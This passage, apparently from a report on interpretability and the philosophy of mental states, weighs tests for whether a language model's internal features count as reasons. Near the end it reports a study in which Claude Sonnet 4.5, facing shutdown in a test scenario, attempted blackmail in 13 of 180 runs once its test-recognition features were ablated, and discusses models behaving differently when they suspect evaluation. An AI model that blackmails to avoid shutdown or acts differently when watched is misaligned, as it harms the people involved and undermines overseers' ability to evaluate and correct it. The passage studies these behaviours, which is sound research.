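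The tests can disagree partly because they measure different things. Swapping a feature, or changing the goals around it, shows what the feature does to produce a particular output. Trying the feature in many tasks, or asking the system to report it, shows what else the system can do with it. "Spanish" does well on this second kind of test even in the row where it has no effect on the output. Similarly, you may know that Charles is rich, and be able to use and report that knowledge, but have poisoned him for some other reason.

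### Four ways to combine the tests

The strictest approach is to require a state to pass every test. Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede discuss one such proposal, by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*. Under this proposal, a representation in a language model counts as a belief only if it is generally accurate, is coherent with the model's other representations, works the same way across domains, and guides what the model does. The last three conditions resemble tests in this report. Accuracy has no counterpart here because a person can act on a mistaken belief.

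If we required all five tests, none of the states in the table would yet count as carrying a reason, including "spider". That might be acceptable for now, but the rule would also exclude too much in the long run. A monkey can't make a verbal report, and people often misreport their motives. Errors would add up as well. Suppose each test wrongly fails a genuine reason one time in five, and the errors are independent. The chance of passing all five is then

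0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

so the rule would reject about two thirds of genuine reasons.

We could instead treat one test as basic and the others as evidence. Smithies's account of belief treats access as basic. But as a test of reasons for a particular output, access gives the wrong result for "Spanish", because the model can report the language even though the state behind that report doesn't seem to affect how the passage continues. A follower of Davidson might make the swap test basic, since it comes closest to testing whether a state causes the output through its content. The swap test gives the right result for "Spanish", but it also counts the area code in a telephone exchange as a reason.

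The test of goals and beliefs is a better candidate. It includes a swap but also requires a change of goal, and an ordinary exchange has no goal to change. The test also excludes stored grammar. It leaves "spider", the two uses of "Spanish" and the line length undecided because nobody has run the full test on them, so that is the next experiment to do.

A looser approach treats reasons as a cluster, so a state qualifies if it passes enough of the tests, with no fixed number and no single test required. Friedman and Duede explain that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a similar view of desire. Drawing on Timothy Schroeder, Cappelen and Dever hold that a system desires something if it has enough of eight typical features, such as being disposed to do what it believes will bring the thing about and tending to have its attention captured by relevant information.

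On this approach "Spanish" would probably count when the model names an author, and "spider" might count too. But adding up passes leads to strange results. A telephone exchange can pass three of the five tests (swap, combination and many tasks), while stored grammar clearly passes only one. The tests also overlap, since researchers usually test a feature on many tasks by repeating a swap, so a state can get several passes for one ability. A cluster view would need to give some tests more weight, which would make it more like the view that one test is basic.

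The remaining approach treats being a reason as a matter of degree, relative to a task. Iwan Williams's work on intentions comes close to this. Williams considers features that directly promote particular words, and function vectors, which are internal states that a model forms from a few examples of a task and that lead it to perform that task. Friedman and Duede report that, in Williams's view, these states can have abstract content, concern words at least ten tokens ahead and direct what the model writes, but show less of the commitment and planning typical of human intentions. The idea that being a reason is relative to a task comes from Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, who think that what a person believes may depend on her situation.

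On this view, "Spanish" is close to being a reason when the model names an author, but not when it continues the passage. The length of a line may be only a causal step when the model breaks lines, and something more like a reason when it finds a first letter. The "spider" direction could help represent the model's reason for answering "8" even if it were useless for other questions about spiders. A speaker's stored grammar would score low even on its own task, because the speaker's other beliefs have so little influence on how the grammar operates.

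This fits the experiments best, but if we define tasks narrowly enough, almost any state that affects an output, including the area code, will look important in its own task. A high score should therefore require some integration within the task, meaning that the state's effect changes sensibly when the goal or the other facts change. Researchers also can't carry scores over from one task to another. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no way to predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space, so for now each kind of task has to be tested separately.

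### Should behaviour come first?

In May 2026, Friedman and Duede objected to the whole strategy of looking inside a model for states that meet a list of conditions. They argued that such methods are too fragile to identify beliefs, desires or intentions, and that researchers should start with what a model does across a wide range of situations.

One argument is that the results depend on which concepts researchers bring to the tests. Models trained on the board game Othello seem to represent the state of the board, but studies got very different results depending on whether they described the squares by colour or by whose they were. One probe seemed to detect truth, but it was trained only on affirmative sentences and failed on negated ones. A better probe might still be tracking what experts widely believe instead of truth, because nearly the same sentences fit both descriptions.

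Friedman and Duede's main worry is that internal methods can't rule out other explanations. Michael Bratman distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. A barrister might accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence, without believing it. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. An internal state that guides the output and is reasonably coherent could be a belief or an acceptance. Friedman and Duede say we need to watch the system in different contexts to tell which.

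Suppose a model writing a rhyming poem plans to end a line with "hat", but "cat" also affects the words leading up to the rhyme. Williams takes this as a sign that the model isn't fully committed to "hat". But people often carry out a plan in a way that leaves a second option open, so the same finding could be a sign of sensible planning.

Friedman and Duede draw on an argument about neuroscience that John Krakauer and colleagues made in 2017. It makes more sense to watch birds fly and then ask what feathers contribute, because nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Some fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Researchers first studied their responses with signals that covered the whole fish. They then watched the fish hunt and realised that such signals mostly came from other fish trying to communicate, while prey produced much narrower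 ones. When they used narrow signals instead, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

For language models, Friedman and Duede propose varying the training and standing instructions, the prompt, the available tools and the history of the conversation. They cite a study in which Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on subjects such as banning single-use plastics, and then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated the subject or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. The researchers learned this without looking inside the models or deciding whether they really had beliefs.

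Much of this criticism is fair, but it applies better to probes, which only read a model's activity, than to swaps. Swaps also measure behaviour, and several of the five tests require them to be done in different contexts. In the Spanish experiment, for example, Gurnee and colleagues varied the task and so found that "Spanish" sometimes has no effect. The objection is correct, though, that the variety has been small. Eight passages and a handful of questions are not much evidence about how a model uses a language in general.

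The distinction between belief and acceptance also matters less for reasons than for beliefs. The barrister's reason for calling a witness can be that her client was at home that night, even if she only accepts this for the purposes of the trial. We can therefore ask whether a feature carries a consideration without first deciding whether the model believes it or only accepts it.

The best reply, though, is that similar behaviour can have different causes. For example, the relaying and recombining models in He and Wu's paper were almost equally accurate, and only interventions distinguished them. Dehaene and Naccache also welcome the chance to look beyond behaviour, because people may read too much into a system's words.

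How a model behaves in a test may also depend on whether it recognises the test. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and finds out that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Gurnee and colleagues ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model never attempted blackmail, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, the share of runs in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs.

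In most of the altered runs the model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so recognising the test was only part of what had kept it from blackmail. The experiment doesn't show whether "this is a test" was a reason for the model or just made blackmail less likely, because it used ablation, and removing so many directions may have had other effects. Still, an observer who saw only the 180 refusals in a row couldn't have told that some of them depended on the scenario looking artificial.

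Friedman and Duede recognise that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is watching, and they could answer that researchers should use more realistic scenarios. That does help. Gurnee and colleagues compared ordinary test prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 with versions rewritten to look like real use, and a lens-based measure of the model's suspicion fell on all eleven sets of prompts, clearly on eight. But some suspicion remained, and they used an internal measure to find out how much.

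The electric fish example supports using both methods. Researchers learned which signals to try by watching the fish hunt, but they still had to apply those signals and study the response to find the mechanism.
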